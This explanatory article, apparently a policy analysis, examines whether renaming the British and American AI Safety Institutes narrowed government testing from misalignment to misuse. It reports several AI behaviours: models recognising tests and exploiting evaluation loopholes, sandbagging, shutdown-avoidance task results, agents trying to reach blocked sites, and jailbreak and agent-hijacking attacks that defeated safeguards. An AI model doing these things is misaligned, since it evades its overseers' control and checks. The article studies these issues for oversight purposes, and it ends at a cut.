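# Did security framing narrow government AI evaluation from misalignment to misuse?

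## What is the dispute about?

Britain and the United States each run a small government body that tests advanced AI systems for dangers to the public. Both governments announced theirs in November 2023, around the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and both chose the name AI Safety Institute. In 2025 both removed "safety" from the name and restated the body's purpose in terms of security and standards. The dispute is about whether the work changed too. Some observers think the testers turned their attention to hackers, weapons and Chinese models, and dropped a less familiar concern, that an AI system might act against the intentions of the people running it. Others think work on that concern continued under a different name.

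### The two institutes and their names

The UK institute has been called the AI Security Institute (AISI) since 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. On its website, AISI describes its technical work as monitoring AI development, evaluating risks to national security and public safety, and advancing "safeguards, alignment, and control". Safeguards are barriers that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Alignment means trying to make a system pursue what its developers intend, and control means trying to limit the damage if it does not. The institute has over 100 technical staff. It began in the science and technology department, but on 22 July 2026 the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that responsibility for it would move to the Cabinet Office,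 which supports the Prime Minister.

The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and has had three names. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to an opinion piece published the next day (Carvao, 2025). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

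That last change, which gave the center its third name, follows from a general instruction about vocabulary and is no evidence of new testing priorities. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The order defines the new term by reference to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The agency's general page on AI, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), has a modification date of 30 September, and by 12 October the center's new name was appearing in the press, in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The opening items in the center's list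 of duties are nearly the same today as when the innovation-policy nonprofit SSTI reproduced the list after the June 2025 renaming, with "SI" in place of "AI".

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks as making voluntary agreements with AI companies, testing models for capabilities that may threaten national security, and assessing the systems of countries the US government calls adversaries. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, gives the center's allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget.

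### Misuse, misalignment and what lies between

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system as a tool. A fraudster who has a model write scam messages is misusing it, and so is a hacker who has it search a hospital's network for weak points. In both cases the model does what its user wants, and the problem is the user's intent. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims, or taking actions, that its developer or operator did not intend, and it can happen even when nobody involved means any harm.

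Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to produce. The report has separate chapters on malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. The malfunctions chapter covers both loss of control and ordinary unreliability.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment does not always lead to it, since engineers may catch a misaligned model and switch it off before they lose control. Misuse could in principle also cause it, if someone deliberately released a model that copies itself from machine to machine.

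Autonomy is how much a model can do unaided over many steps. Testers might check whether a model can obtain money or computing power, or copy itself to another server. The results are relevant to both misuse and misalignment. A model that works alone for hours saves a criminal a lot of labour, and a misaligned model would need the same ability to achieve much. An institute can therefore publish autonomy results for years without revealing which danger its staff had in mind, so part of the record is hard to interpret.

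### Can it break in, and would it?

Testers can study the same model in two different ways. The first is a capability test, which measures what the model can do when testers make it try. Suppose they have a practice network of ten computers. They tell the model to break into the file server and fetch a marked document, give it hacking tools, switch off any safeguards that would make it refuse, and run the test 100 times. Say it succeeds in 70 of those runs.

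The second test uses the same model and network but a different assignment. The model has to summarise last quarter's sales from a shared folder, but one file is missing. There is a copy on the file server, which the model has no permission to enter. Nobody mentions hacking, and it would be acceptable for the model to report that the file is missing and stop. Suppose it tries to break in anyway in 2 runs out of 100. This is a propensity test, which measures what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave.

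The figures are invented, but real ones would combine in the same way:

P(uninvited break-in) = P(tries uninvited) × P(succeeds, given that it tries)

The propensity test gives an estimate of the first factor and the capability test an estimate of the second. Here the product is 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.014, or about 14 uninvited break-ins for every thousand assignments of this sort. (That assumes the model is as skilful, and as well equipped, when it acts on its own account as when somebody orders it to.)

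Someone worried about misuse can nearly ignore the first factor, how often a model tries to cause harm uninstructed, because a criminal will supply the instruction. A 70 per cent success rate at hacking is alarming even if the model never hacks without being told to. Someone worried about misalignment needs both numbers. A model that often tries and always fails is misaligned and, for now, fairly harmless, though its successor may not be. An institute that ran only capability tests would learn a good deal about misuse, but it would learn only how severe the harm from misalignment could be, not how likely it was.

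Propensity tests are also harder to trust, because they work only if the model believes the staged situation is real. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Zero break-ins in the second test might mean that the model respects permissions, or that it recognised the test.

### The two readings

Security framing here means describing an institute's purpose as protection against national security threats and crime. On the narrowing reading, this framing moved evaluation from misalignment towards misuse. The announcements offer plenty of support for this. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release on renaming its institute, every example of a serious risk is something people do with AI: developing chemical and biological weapons,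 carrying out cyber-attacks, committing fraud, and abusing children. The only new team it announced was a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office. In the United States, NIST directs the center towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

The claim that security framing narrowed evaluation is strongest as an account of how organisations behave, because it doesn't require anyone to have decided to drop misalignment. Security work usually starts from an adversary. Partners in defence laboratories and police forces bring problems that involve adversaries, managers hire people to solve them, and the results are used to support the next budget request. Misalignment involves no adversary, and much of the concern about it relates to systems that developers have yet to build, so a preference for demonstrable risks would quietly exclude it.

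Several early commentators saw some kind of shift. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* treated the British change as a significant departure from the 2023 mandate, and Carvao thought the American one moved the emphasis from safety to secure innovation. AI Now (2025), a research institute critical of the AI industry, raised a different objection, that the British government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. Someone could share that concern and still believe that tests for misalignment continued as before.

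On the continuity reading, they did carry on. A model that deceives its operator or escapes the environment built to contain it is a security problem in any sensible sense of the word, so the new language leaves room for it. Kyle made this point himself ten days after Munich, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee. Citing the first *International AI Safety Report*, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come not only from malicious actors but "from the models themselves", and that the country must not ignore them. In a written statement to Parliament the same day, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, repeated the warning, called the institute critical to this mission, and said the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". MacKenzie made a milder version of the argument about the American institute in *Commerce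 Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a release from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which presented the June 2025 change as a continuation of the core mission under a new name.

An organisational argument also supports this reading. Researchers who have spent two years learning to test for deception still know how to do it after a minister renames their organisation. If politicians had lost interest in "safety" but would still pay for "security", the new name may even have protected the work.

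Both camps can quote Kyle's sentence in the press release, which said that the institute's work "won't change" and that a "renewed focus" would protect citizens from people seeking to use AI against them. Each of these statements does little to settle the dispute, because ministers have good reason to promise continuity and the commentators were reacting within days or weeks to an announcement, before the renamed bodies had a record to check.

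### Four things that could have narrowed

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "narrowed", which people apply to at least four different things. One is the written mandate, the list of duties a government gives its institute. Anyone can compare two versions of a mandate line by line, but the staff's work can stay the same after the list is shortened, or gradually shift when the list hasn't changed.

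A second measure is the share of staff time, money and computing power that goes to each subject. This is probably what most people care about, and it is the hardest to see from outside. A total budget of $10 million, for example, does not show how managers divide it. Shares can also mislead when an institute is growing. If 10 of its 50 researchers work on misalignment one year and 15 of 100 do so two years later, the number working on it has grown by half, but their share has fallen from 20 per cent to 15.

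Published output is a third thing, and it can part company with effort for reasons that have nothing to do with priorities.

The fourth is the range of threats an institute covers at all, even thinly. The British government narrowed this range by ruling out a focus on bias and freedom of speech, and widened it by adding a team for criminal misuse. Neither step concerned misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report* made a comparable change without changing its name. Its 2026 edition leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, but keeps loss of control. So a body can narrow considerably without moving from misalignment to misuse, and only that move is in dispute. The narrowing claim could also be right about a mandate but wrong about the work done under it, or right about one country but wrong about the other.

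### A rule for sorting the published work

Most of the public evidence comes from the two institutes' releases. Comparing these releases requires a fixed sorting rule, which here is to classify each piece of work by the main question it was meant to answer.

| Class | Main question |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Could a person use the model to do harm? |
| Autonomy | How much can the model do unaided? |
| Misalignment | Does the model act against its operator's intentions? |
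| Oversight | Can people detect and correct what the model does? |
| Other | None of these (testing methods, organisation, social effects) |

Each output gets one class, even if it touches on several. A separate yes-or-no entry records whether it is a foreign-model evaluation, meaning an assessment of a model from a country the US government calls an adversary (in practice, China). The entry is separate because these assessments can test for anything, from hacking skill to hidden behaviour directed against the model's user, and counting them all as misuse would decide part of the dispute in advance.

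*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, compares the hacking ability of open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, with that of closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Such a test also gives some evidence of what models can do unaided, but the comparison is mainly useful for judging how soon strong hacking skills become available to anyone who can download a model, so the study belongs under misuse. Both open models come from Chinese companies, so the foreign-model entry is yes. Such evaluations are not unique to the American center, since a British team produced this one.

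The institute's study of persuasion, published in *Science*, is harder to classify. It used large-scale experiments to find out what makes conversational AI persuasive. Under the rule it goes into the last class, as work on social effects, because its main question is how models persuade people rather than what a propagandist could do with one. However, Bengio and colleagues list influence and manipulation under malicious use, so anyone following their scheme would count the study as misuse. A few such decisions can change the result of a short tally, so borderline cases need marking.

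### Why counting publications is not enough

Even a list of published evaluations that everyone agreed on would be weak evidence of effort. The most obvious reason is that the US center has stopped publishing its research, according to a November 2026 Associated Press report, and Congress had begun asking why in August. A count for that autumn would show almost nothing in any class, however busy the testers were. Some results may never have been meant for the public. NIST assigns the center to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, but the center also works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on evaluations that may leave no public record.

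Published work is unlikely to be a fair sample of the testing that governments do. Testers who examine an American company's unreleased model under a voluntary agreement probably have to consider what the company will let them publish, while those who download a Chinese open-weight model have no such partner. Published work could therefore lean towards foreign models even if staff spent most of their time on other work. Counting publications also gives a set of large-scale experiments in *Science* the same weight as a short blog post, and comparing British and American totals directly would partly measure the difference between their budgets.

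The public record can more easily show that work on misalignment continued than that it stopped. A single published test for misalignment is enough to show that some of this work took place after the renaming, but a lack of published tests could mean that the work stopped, continued in secret, or was never cleared for release. Anyone arguing from the public record that an institute gave up on misalignment therefore needs other evidence, such as a change in its mandate, a cut in staff, or testimony from people who worked there.

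## What did government evaluators test before the names changed?

Judging whether security framing narrowed the testing requires knowing how broad it was before. In Britain, the earlier period ends on 13 February 2025, the day before the institute took its new name. In the United States, it ends in early June 2025. The scores from that period are out of date, so what the evaluators chose to test is more useful here than the results. The models that the UK institute, which publishes as UK AISI, tested in early 2024 struggled with puzzles for university students. By spring 2026, it had seen two models complete a simulated multi-step cyber-attack from start to finish.

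### Britain's first published tests

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the institute a broad initial mission, to minimise surprise to "the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Before the Bletchley summit, the government had named three areas of risk, according to UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*: misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems. In February 2024 the UK government said that tests of autonomous systems would cover the ability to replicate, deceive humans and create more powerful AI models. This list included deception as an ability, which a capability test can measure.

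The first results, UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024), came out on 20 May 2024 and covered five language models already in public use, which were given colour names to hide their identities. The testers measured hacking skill with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a string of text hidden in a computer file or system. The strongest models solved more than half of the challenges written for high-school students but made little progress on those for university students. On more than 600 chemistry and biology questions, most of the models did about as well as people with doctorates. The testers also used simple attacks to get past the models' safeguards, and every model they attacked answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts.

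Their fourth subject was agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out a series of actions. The testers gave two reasons for studying them, misuse and "inadvertent misalignment", by which they meant a model doing things that humans did not intend. Although misalignment was part of the motive, the tests measured how well models could do ordinary office and engineering work, such as repairing a Linux machine or building a web app. Two models completed between 20 and 40 per cent of the tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour, and none of the longer ones.

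In UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published the same day, the institute's chair, however, wrote that it was "particularly interested" in how agents might help malicious actors in areas such as cybercrime, chemistry and biology. Its advisory board already included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. The report came out nine months before Kyle's speech in Munich, while the institute still had "safety" in its name.

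### Two joint tests with the Americans

In late 2024 the two governments jointly tested two American models before their release, first an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests during a short period of access and shared its findings with the developer before release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the official overview of the Sonnet tests, lists question answering, agent tasks, probing by scientific experts, and red teaming, in which specialists try to defeat a model's safeguards.

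The full technical report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers the same subjects except safeguards. The testers received a version of o1 that lacked some of the protections planned for release. In most of the practical tests, the testers' software gave the model a task and a list of tools. The model proposed a command, the software ran it in an isolated environment, and the model used the result to choose its next step.

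| Test | Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning programs | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the two hacking rows, a model gets credit for a task if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts. "Apprentice" means the level of someone with one to three years of professional experience. For the machine-learning programs, 0 per cent means no improvement on the starting program and 100 per cent means the best human result.

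Small differences in this table mean little. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36 per cent on the British apprentice tasks in November and 46 per cent in December, when it was the best comparison model for o1. There were 14 tasks in November and 13 in December, so those scores are consistent with 5 successes and then 6. The o1 report gives two figures for o1 on these tasks, 46 per cent in its summary and 36 per cent in its detailed results. The official overview, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, also gives the lower figure.

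The American testers published biology results, but the British testers said only that they were not publishing theirs at that time. The Americans used a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, and Sonnet did worse than human experts on three of the five groups they chose. It matched the experts at reading tables and slightly beat them at handling DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools.

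The safeguard tests on Sonnet were about misuse. An attack that the UK institute had devised against the previous Sonnet made the new one comply with 78 per cent of the harmful requests in a public test set on the first try, and 98 per cent within five tries. Another attack, aimed at agents, raised the share of harmful tasks the model complied with from 13 to 84 per cent. For some of this work the UK institute used a private set of 115 requests for help with crime, which it had written in consultation with the Home Office. That cooperation began at least three months before the government announced the joint criminal misuse team along with the new name.

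### What the joint tests left out

Neither joint report contains a propensity test. The safeguard tests did measure a tendency, how readily a model refused, but only in response to harmful requests.

Some of the capability tests were still relevant to loss of control, though a reader could easily miss them because the o1 report lists them under software engineering. In one, called Avoid Shutdown, the model has to set up a program that will write a particular value to a file after the testers have shut the model down. An adversary tries to stop it, for example by ending the processes the model started. Across 28 versions of the task, o1 succeeded in 11 per cent of attempts and Sonnet in 21 per cent. With ten tries at each version, Sonnet succeeded at least once on 71 per cent of them. In another task, the model had to build a fake copy of Anthropic's online service that would steal users'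 access keys, and o1 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. These results help to assess whether a model that resisted its operators would succeed, but they don't measure how likely it is to try.

The Sonnet report also mentions behaviour that nobody had asked for. In 2024, the British staff listed "instances where the agent tried to access blocked sites" among the technical limitations of the agent in their hacking tests, alongside a faulty Python tool. They gave no count or explanation. The attempts may have been harmless, since a model might look online for documentation, but a study of propensity would have started from this kind of observation.

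Developers were already studying deceptive behaviour. OpenAI's safety report on o1, the *o1 System Card* (2024), describes research on monitoring the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) for signs of deception. The omission from the government reports was therefore a decision about either what to test or what to publish, but it is not known which. UK AISI said in November 2024 that it had evaluated 16 models in its first year, but by then it had published detailed results for only the five anonymised ones.

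### The British plan for loss of control

In August 2024 the UK institute announced a programme of research on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The programme was to focus on loss of control and autonomy in models more advanced than any that existed. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* said that arguments based on capability tests were enough for the time being, because existing models lacked the abilities needed to cause irreversible loss of human control.

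The reasoning is sound when a model is very unlikely to be able to escape human control. If it could succeed in at most one attempt in 10,000, the chance of escape on each occasion would be at most one in 10,000, even if the model tried every time. Testing its propensity to try could only lower that already tiny estimate.

Testers can use capability scores to avoid studying a model's propensities, or what it tends to do, only if they can find the upper limit of what it can do. In the o1 report, the British team said it lacked the time to find that limit for the model's hacking abilities. This hardly mattered for irreversible loss of control in 2024, when models failed most tasks that would take an expert an hour or more, but it would matter more as models improved. A model might also sandbag, or perform badly on purpose during a test. Its capability score would then depend on its propensities,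 so testers couldn't use the score to avoid studying them. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, listed sandbagging by future models among the open problems on 10 February 2025, four days before the renaming.

For its programme on loss of control, the institute had started collaborations with two leading AI companies and several outside groups. Apollo Research was to work on evaluations that examine a model's internal workings, and Redwood Research on control, including ways to contain a model that might try to subvert its restrictions. The institute was also hiring research scientists for the programme. In November 2024, UK AISI published the programme's first detailed product, a template for arguing that a system is unable to cause a certain harm. Its worked example was offensive hacking, so by the time of the renaming, the programme's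 most visible result was a document about cyber capability.

### National security in Washington

In the United States, the turn to national security came before the renaming, under a different president. On 20 November 2024, the day after the Sonnet results, the Commerce Department under Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. The US center chaired it. Its first members came from the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health.

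NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the subjects for joint testing as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities, "and more". It does not name loss of control. It gives the purpose as keeping America's lead in AI and preventing adversaries from misusing American innovation. Within weeks of the taskforce's creation, and perhaps because of it, experts from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency helped with the American hacking tests on o1, and experts from Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health helped with biology. The taskforce, called TRAINS, survived the change of administration and by May 2026 had participants from more than ten agencies.

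The center's main guidance for AI developers also focused on misuse. In early 2025, the center released a second public draft of its guidelines on managing misuse risk. Its news list for those months, which NIST still keeps online, includes no companion document on misalignment.

### The count

The UK institute's blog archive holds 25 posts from 5 February 2024 to 13 February 2025. The American list is less complete. It has five items from before June 2025: one of the two joint tests, the misuse guidelines, TRAINS, a meeting of the international network of safety institutes, and a post on AI agent hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an agent reads. The other joint test and a trial exercise, which the list omits, bring the total to seven. NIST says that in the trial, American, British and Singaporean staff ran three standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 to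 learn how to test a model together.

| Class | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 0 |
| Misalignment | 0 | 0 |
| Oversight | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 18 | 2 |
| Total | 25 | 7 |

The joint tests appear in both columns, so the columns can't be added together. None of the items is known to be an evaluation of a foreign model, but the May 2024 tests used disguised names, so we can't be certain.

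The five British entries under misuse are the May 2024 results, the two joint tests, the template on hacking ability and a set of principles for testing misuse safeguards. The autonomy entry is an institute-funded study of researchers' views on automating AI research. Most of the other entries are announcements, progress reports, software releases and notes on method.

Several of these classifications are debatable. Plans with a definite subject are classified by that subject, so TRAINS falls under misuse and the August 2024 safety case plan falls under oversight. Hijacking falls under misuse because a person causes the harm, but others might classify it differently. The May 2024 results and the joint tests could partly count as autonomy. A generous reading of misalignment could include the safety case plan and the February 2025 post by Buhl and colleagues, but that class would then contain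 one plan and one discussion of method, and no test of a model.

### Was there anything to remove?

These counts suggest an objection to the claim that security framing narrowed evaluation. If neither government had published a test for misalignment before the names changed, the new framing could not have led either to drop one. The testers also worked with police and intelligence experts while their institutions still had "safety" in their names.

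This is correct for published tests, and it rules out the simplest version of the narrowing story. It is less certain for effort, since most of the British evaluations in the first year left no detailed public results. The claim also assumes that security framing began with the renaming, which is doubtful for the American center because TRAINS already amounted to security framing. If such framing draws staff towards misuse, some of the effect may already be present in the American figures from before June 2025, and comparing the months before and after the renaming would understate it.

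Defenders of the narrowing reading have another reply, which is that 2024 was too early for the work to show. The field was young, the institute itself said that capability tests were enough only for existing models, and it had recruited people and partners for what would come next. On this view the right comparison is with the growth that would have happened under the old framing. An institute that ran no misalignment tests in one year, planned four for the next and then ran one would show an increase on paper and still have cut its programme. (Those numbers are invented.)

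This reply preserves the interpretation that evaluation narrowed, but makes it harder to check, because nobody can observe growth that did not happen. Britain's August 2024 plan provides a partial standard for comparison. It named subjects, methods and partners, so an observer can check whether work on control, sandbagging and loss of control appeared or faded after February 2025. The American publications from before the renaming contain no equivalent plan, so anyone who argues that the US center would otherwise have built up its work on misalignment has to rely on other evidence of what its staff intended.

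## What did the new mandates add, keep and drop?

The British institute's mandate included the risk of losing control of AI from the start. In the institute's founding paper of November 2023, the UK government listed four subjects for early evaluations: abilities that criminals could exploit, effects on society, the strength of the safeguards around AI systems, and loss of control. For loss of control, it proposed to measure whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt when people tried to intervene. A summary elsewhere in the paper mentions "abilities and tendencies" that might lead to loss of control. Propensity tests therefore fell within the original remit, but only narrowly, because the fuller description mentions only abilities.

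The mandate also included bias. The founding paper lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination under effects on society, along with manipulation, harms to privacy and effects on trust in institutions. When the UK government launched the institute, it promised to explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme risk of "humanity losing control of AI completely". Security was not a later addition, since the founding paper puts both safety and security in scope.

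### Three British statements in ten days

The government restated the institute's purpose in the press release of 14 February 2025, and Kyle restated it on 24 February in the letter to Onwurah and the written statement to Parliament. Most of the additions concern crime, defence and foreign models.

The clearest addition is the criminal misuse team, which the institute set up with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The UK government named only one subject for the team, the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse, and wanted it to explore ways to prevent abusers from using the technology. The research would support a planned law against owning AI tools optimised for making such images. The press release gives no headcount or budget, so it is unclear whether the team brought in new people or took them from other projects.

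The defence link was not entirely new. The press release presents the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, as a future partner, but Kyle's (2025) letter to Onwurah described a close collaboration that was already under way. The same letter includes an instruction for the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". In the written statement, Kyle said that American companies had led in taking security risks seriously, but that Britain needed to scrutinise models from every jurisdiction. This gave the institute a political reason to test Chinese models, but did not specify what to test them for.

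The government said openly that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle pointed to other work on such matters in the science and technology department. This included the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly.

Loss of control is a less obvious case. The press release does not mention it. Kyle's warning about risks from the models themselves appears in the letter and the statement ten days later, but without a team, a partner or a list of tests. Loss of control had been one of four evaluation subjects, so it clearly became less prominent. However, the founding paper is a long policy document that lists many research topics, and a press release was bound to leave out much of it. None of the February texts withdraws the founding paper.

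UK AISI describes its work more fully than the minister did. Its seven examples of research areas include alignment, control and autonomy. They also include how AI could influence people's views and how to make society more resilient as AI spreads, so the exclusion of bias did not extend to all social questions.

### Washington changed the vocabulary first

In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's order that had led to the US institute, but he kept the institute. In early March, NIST sent new terms to the members of its consortium, a group of outside organisations that collaborate with the institute under research agreements.

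WIRED obtained details of NIST's new terms for members and reported them in an article that EMEA Tribune also published, as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". It also cut the development of tools for labelling synthetic content and tracing where content came from. The trade publication Biometric Update also reported the deletions. One working group was to produce testing tools "to expand America's global AI position".

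These edits went further than the British exclusion of bias. NIST removed the term "AI safety", a common heading for research on misalignment, along with the language of fairness. But the agreement set terms for partners, and WIRED was unsure the wording would affect what most researchers did. Stella Biderman, who leads Eleuther, a nonprofit in the consortium, told the magazine that rewriting the plan was probably "necessary to continue to exist". That fear was reasonable, because the administration had recently fired dozens of people at NIST. Her comment gives some support to the idea that the new language protected existing work, but it comes from one partner and predates the renaming by three months.

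"Bias" also changed meaning. In the older language of fairness, it mostly meant discrimination, for example against people with low incomes, but in the new agreement it meant a model's political slant.

The consortium kept "safety" in its name for another year, until it became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) listed the topics then open to members, including "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations". That title does not specify the kind of bias. NIST also restarted the old consortium's group on chemical and biological security and required existing members to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

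### The American task list

Five days before the June 2025 announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration planned to use that name, which kept the word "safety". A source who had seen an early draft of the press release said the draft gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. If that is right, somebody in the administration treated the name and the duties as separate, and the loss of the word is poor evidence that the duties changed.

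Lutnick's final list has six clauses, which NIST still uses.

| Task | Whose AI systems? |
|---|---|
| Develop security guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards | Any |
| Make voluntary agreements with companies and lead unclassified tests for national security risks | Any |
| Assess capabilities, the adoption of foreign systems and international competition | American and adversaries' |
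| Look for security vulnerabilities, foreign influence, backdoors and covert malicious behaviour | Adversaries' |
| Develop and run tests with defence, intelligence and other agencies | Not specified |
| Oppose burdensome foreign regulation and promote American dominance of standards | American |

The autumn 2026 renaming kept the important wording. NIST still has the instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quoted in June 2025. The clause on "adversaries' AI systems" also remains, except that "AI" is now "SI".

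Trump justified the name "superintelligence" by arguing that "artificial" did not describe the technology accurately (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Some experts consider the new name more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, 2026).

The previous administration issued its instructions on 24 October 2024, in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024). According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the memorandum called on the institute to arrange voluntary tests of frontier models before their release, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". Lutnick's list has the first three in the same order but leaves out autonomy.

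The removal of autonomy from the list is the best textual evidence that the American mandate narrowed. But the words "such as" make the three subjects examples, so the center can still test autonomy, even if "demonstrable" might favour risks that testers can already show. Autonomy also matters for misuse, so its removal doesn't prove that anyone was thinking about misalignment. Still, autonomy was the item with the most bearing on loss of control, and a manager who wanted to cut that work could have cited its removal.

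The clause on backdoors seems at first to restore some testing for misalignment. A backdoor is a hidden flaw or instruction that somebody plants in a system. In an AI model, it might cause harmful behaviour only when a certain word or date appears. Testers who search for "covert, malicious behavior" have to check whether a model is secretly acting against its user, which is close to testing for misalignment.

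However, the clause covers only adversaries' systems. A Chinese model and an American model might both copy a user's files to an outside server without permission, but NIST explicitly assigns the center to look for such conduct only in the Chinese model. To look for it in the American one, the staff would have to rely on the more general clauses, for instance by treating it as a demonstrable risk to national security. They could probably do so, but the list includes no instruction to do it.

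The list also changed the center's international role. The institute had worked with allied countries under Biden, but Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the center would now defend American companies against foreign rules. It also quotes Lutnick's complaint that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". So the American version of security framing came with a promise of light regulation and some suspicion of how earlier officials had used the word "security".

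### Interpretability and control in the Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after the renaming, the White House published a wider strategy, the *2025 AI Action Plan*. It made the center the lead for testing frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The plan justifies testing American models on the grounds that their risks are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. This is a case for studying misuse rather than misalignment, because a model that disobeyed its American operator would be a problem whether or not an adversary ever built one like it.

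The plan also repeats the task of searching adversaries' systems for backdoors, particularly where American infrastructure and businesses depend on those systems. Another task is to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Here "alignment" means agreement with a political line, so searching official documents for the word will return some results that aren't about misalignment.

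Another part of the plan comes closer to the subject. The government acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", that developers often cannot explain a particular output, and that this makes behaviour hard to predict. It recommended a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for long-range technology, in collaboration with the center and the National Science Foundation. The programme would cover interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs), "AI control systems" and resistance to attack. The plan also proposed a hackathon in which academics would test systems for transparency, security vulnerabilities and "use control".

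Unlike the clause on backdoors, this part applies to American models, and better interpretability might reveal a model that pursues its own aims. That makes it real but indirect evidence for the continuity reading. The stated purpose is to make AI dependable enough for defence and other work where lives are at stake, and the passage doesn't mention models that deceive or resist people. It also doesn't define "control", which could mean limiting the damage from a misaligned model or just making a system follow commands reliably. The center's role is to collaborate on research that DARPA leads, so it could carry out the whole recommendation without testing any model for misalignment.

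### What observers thought had gone

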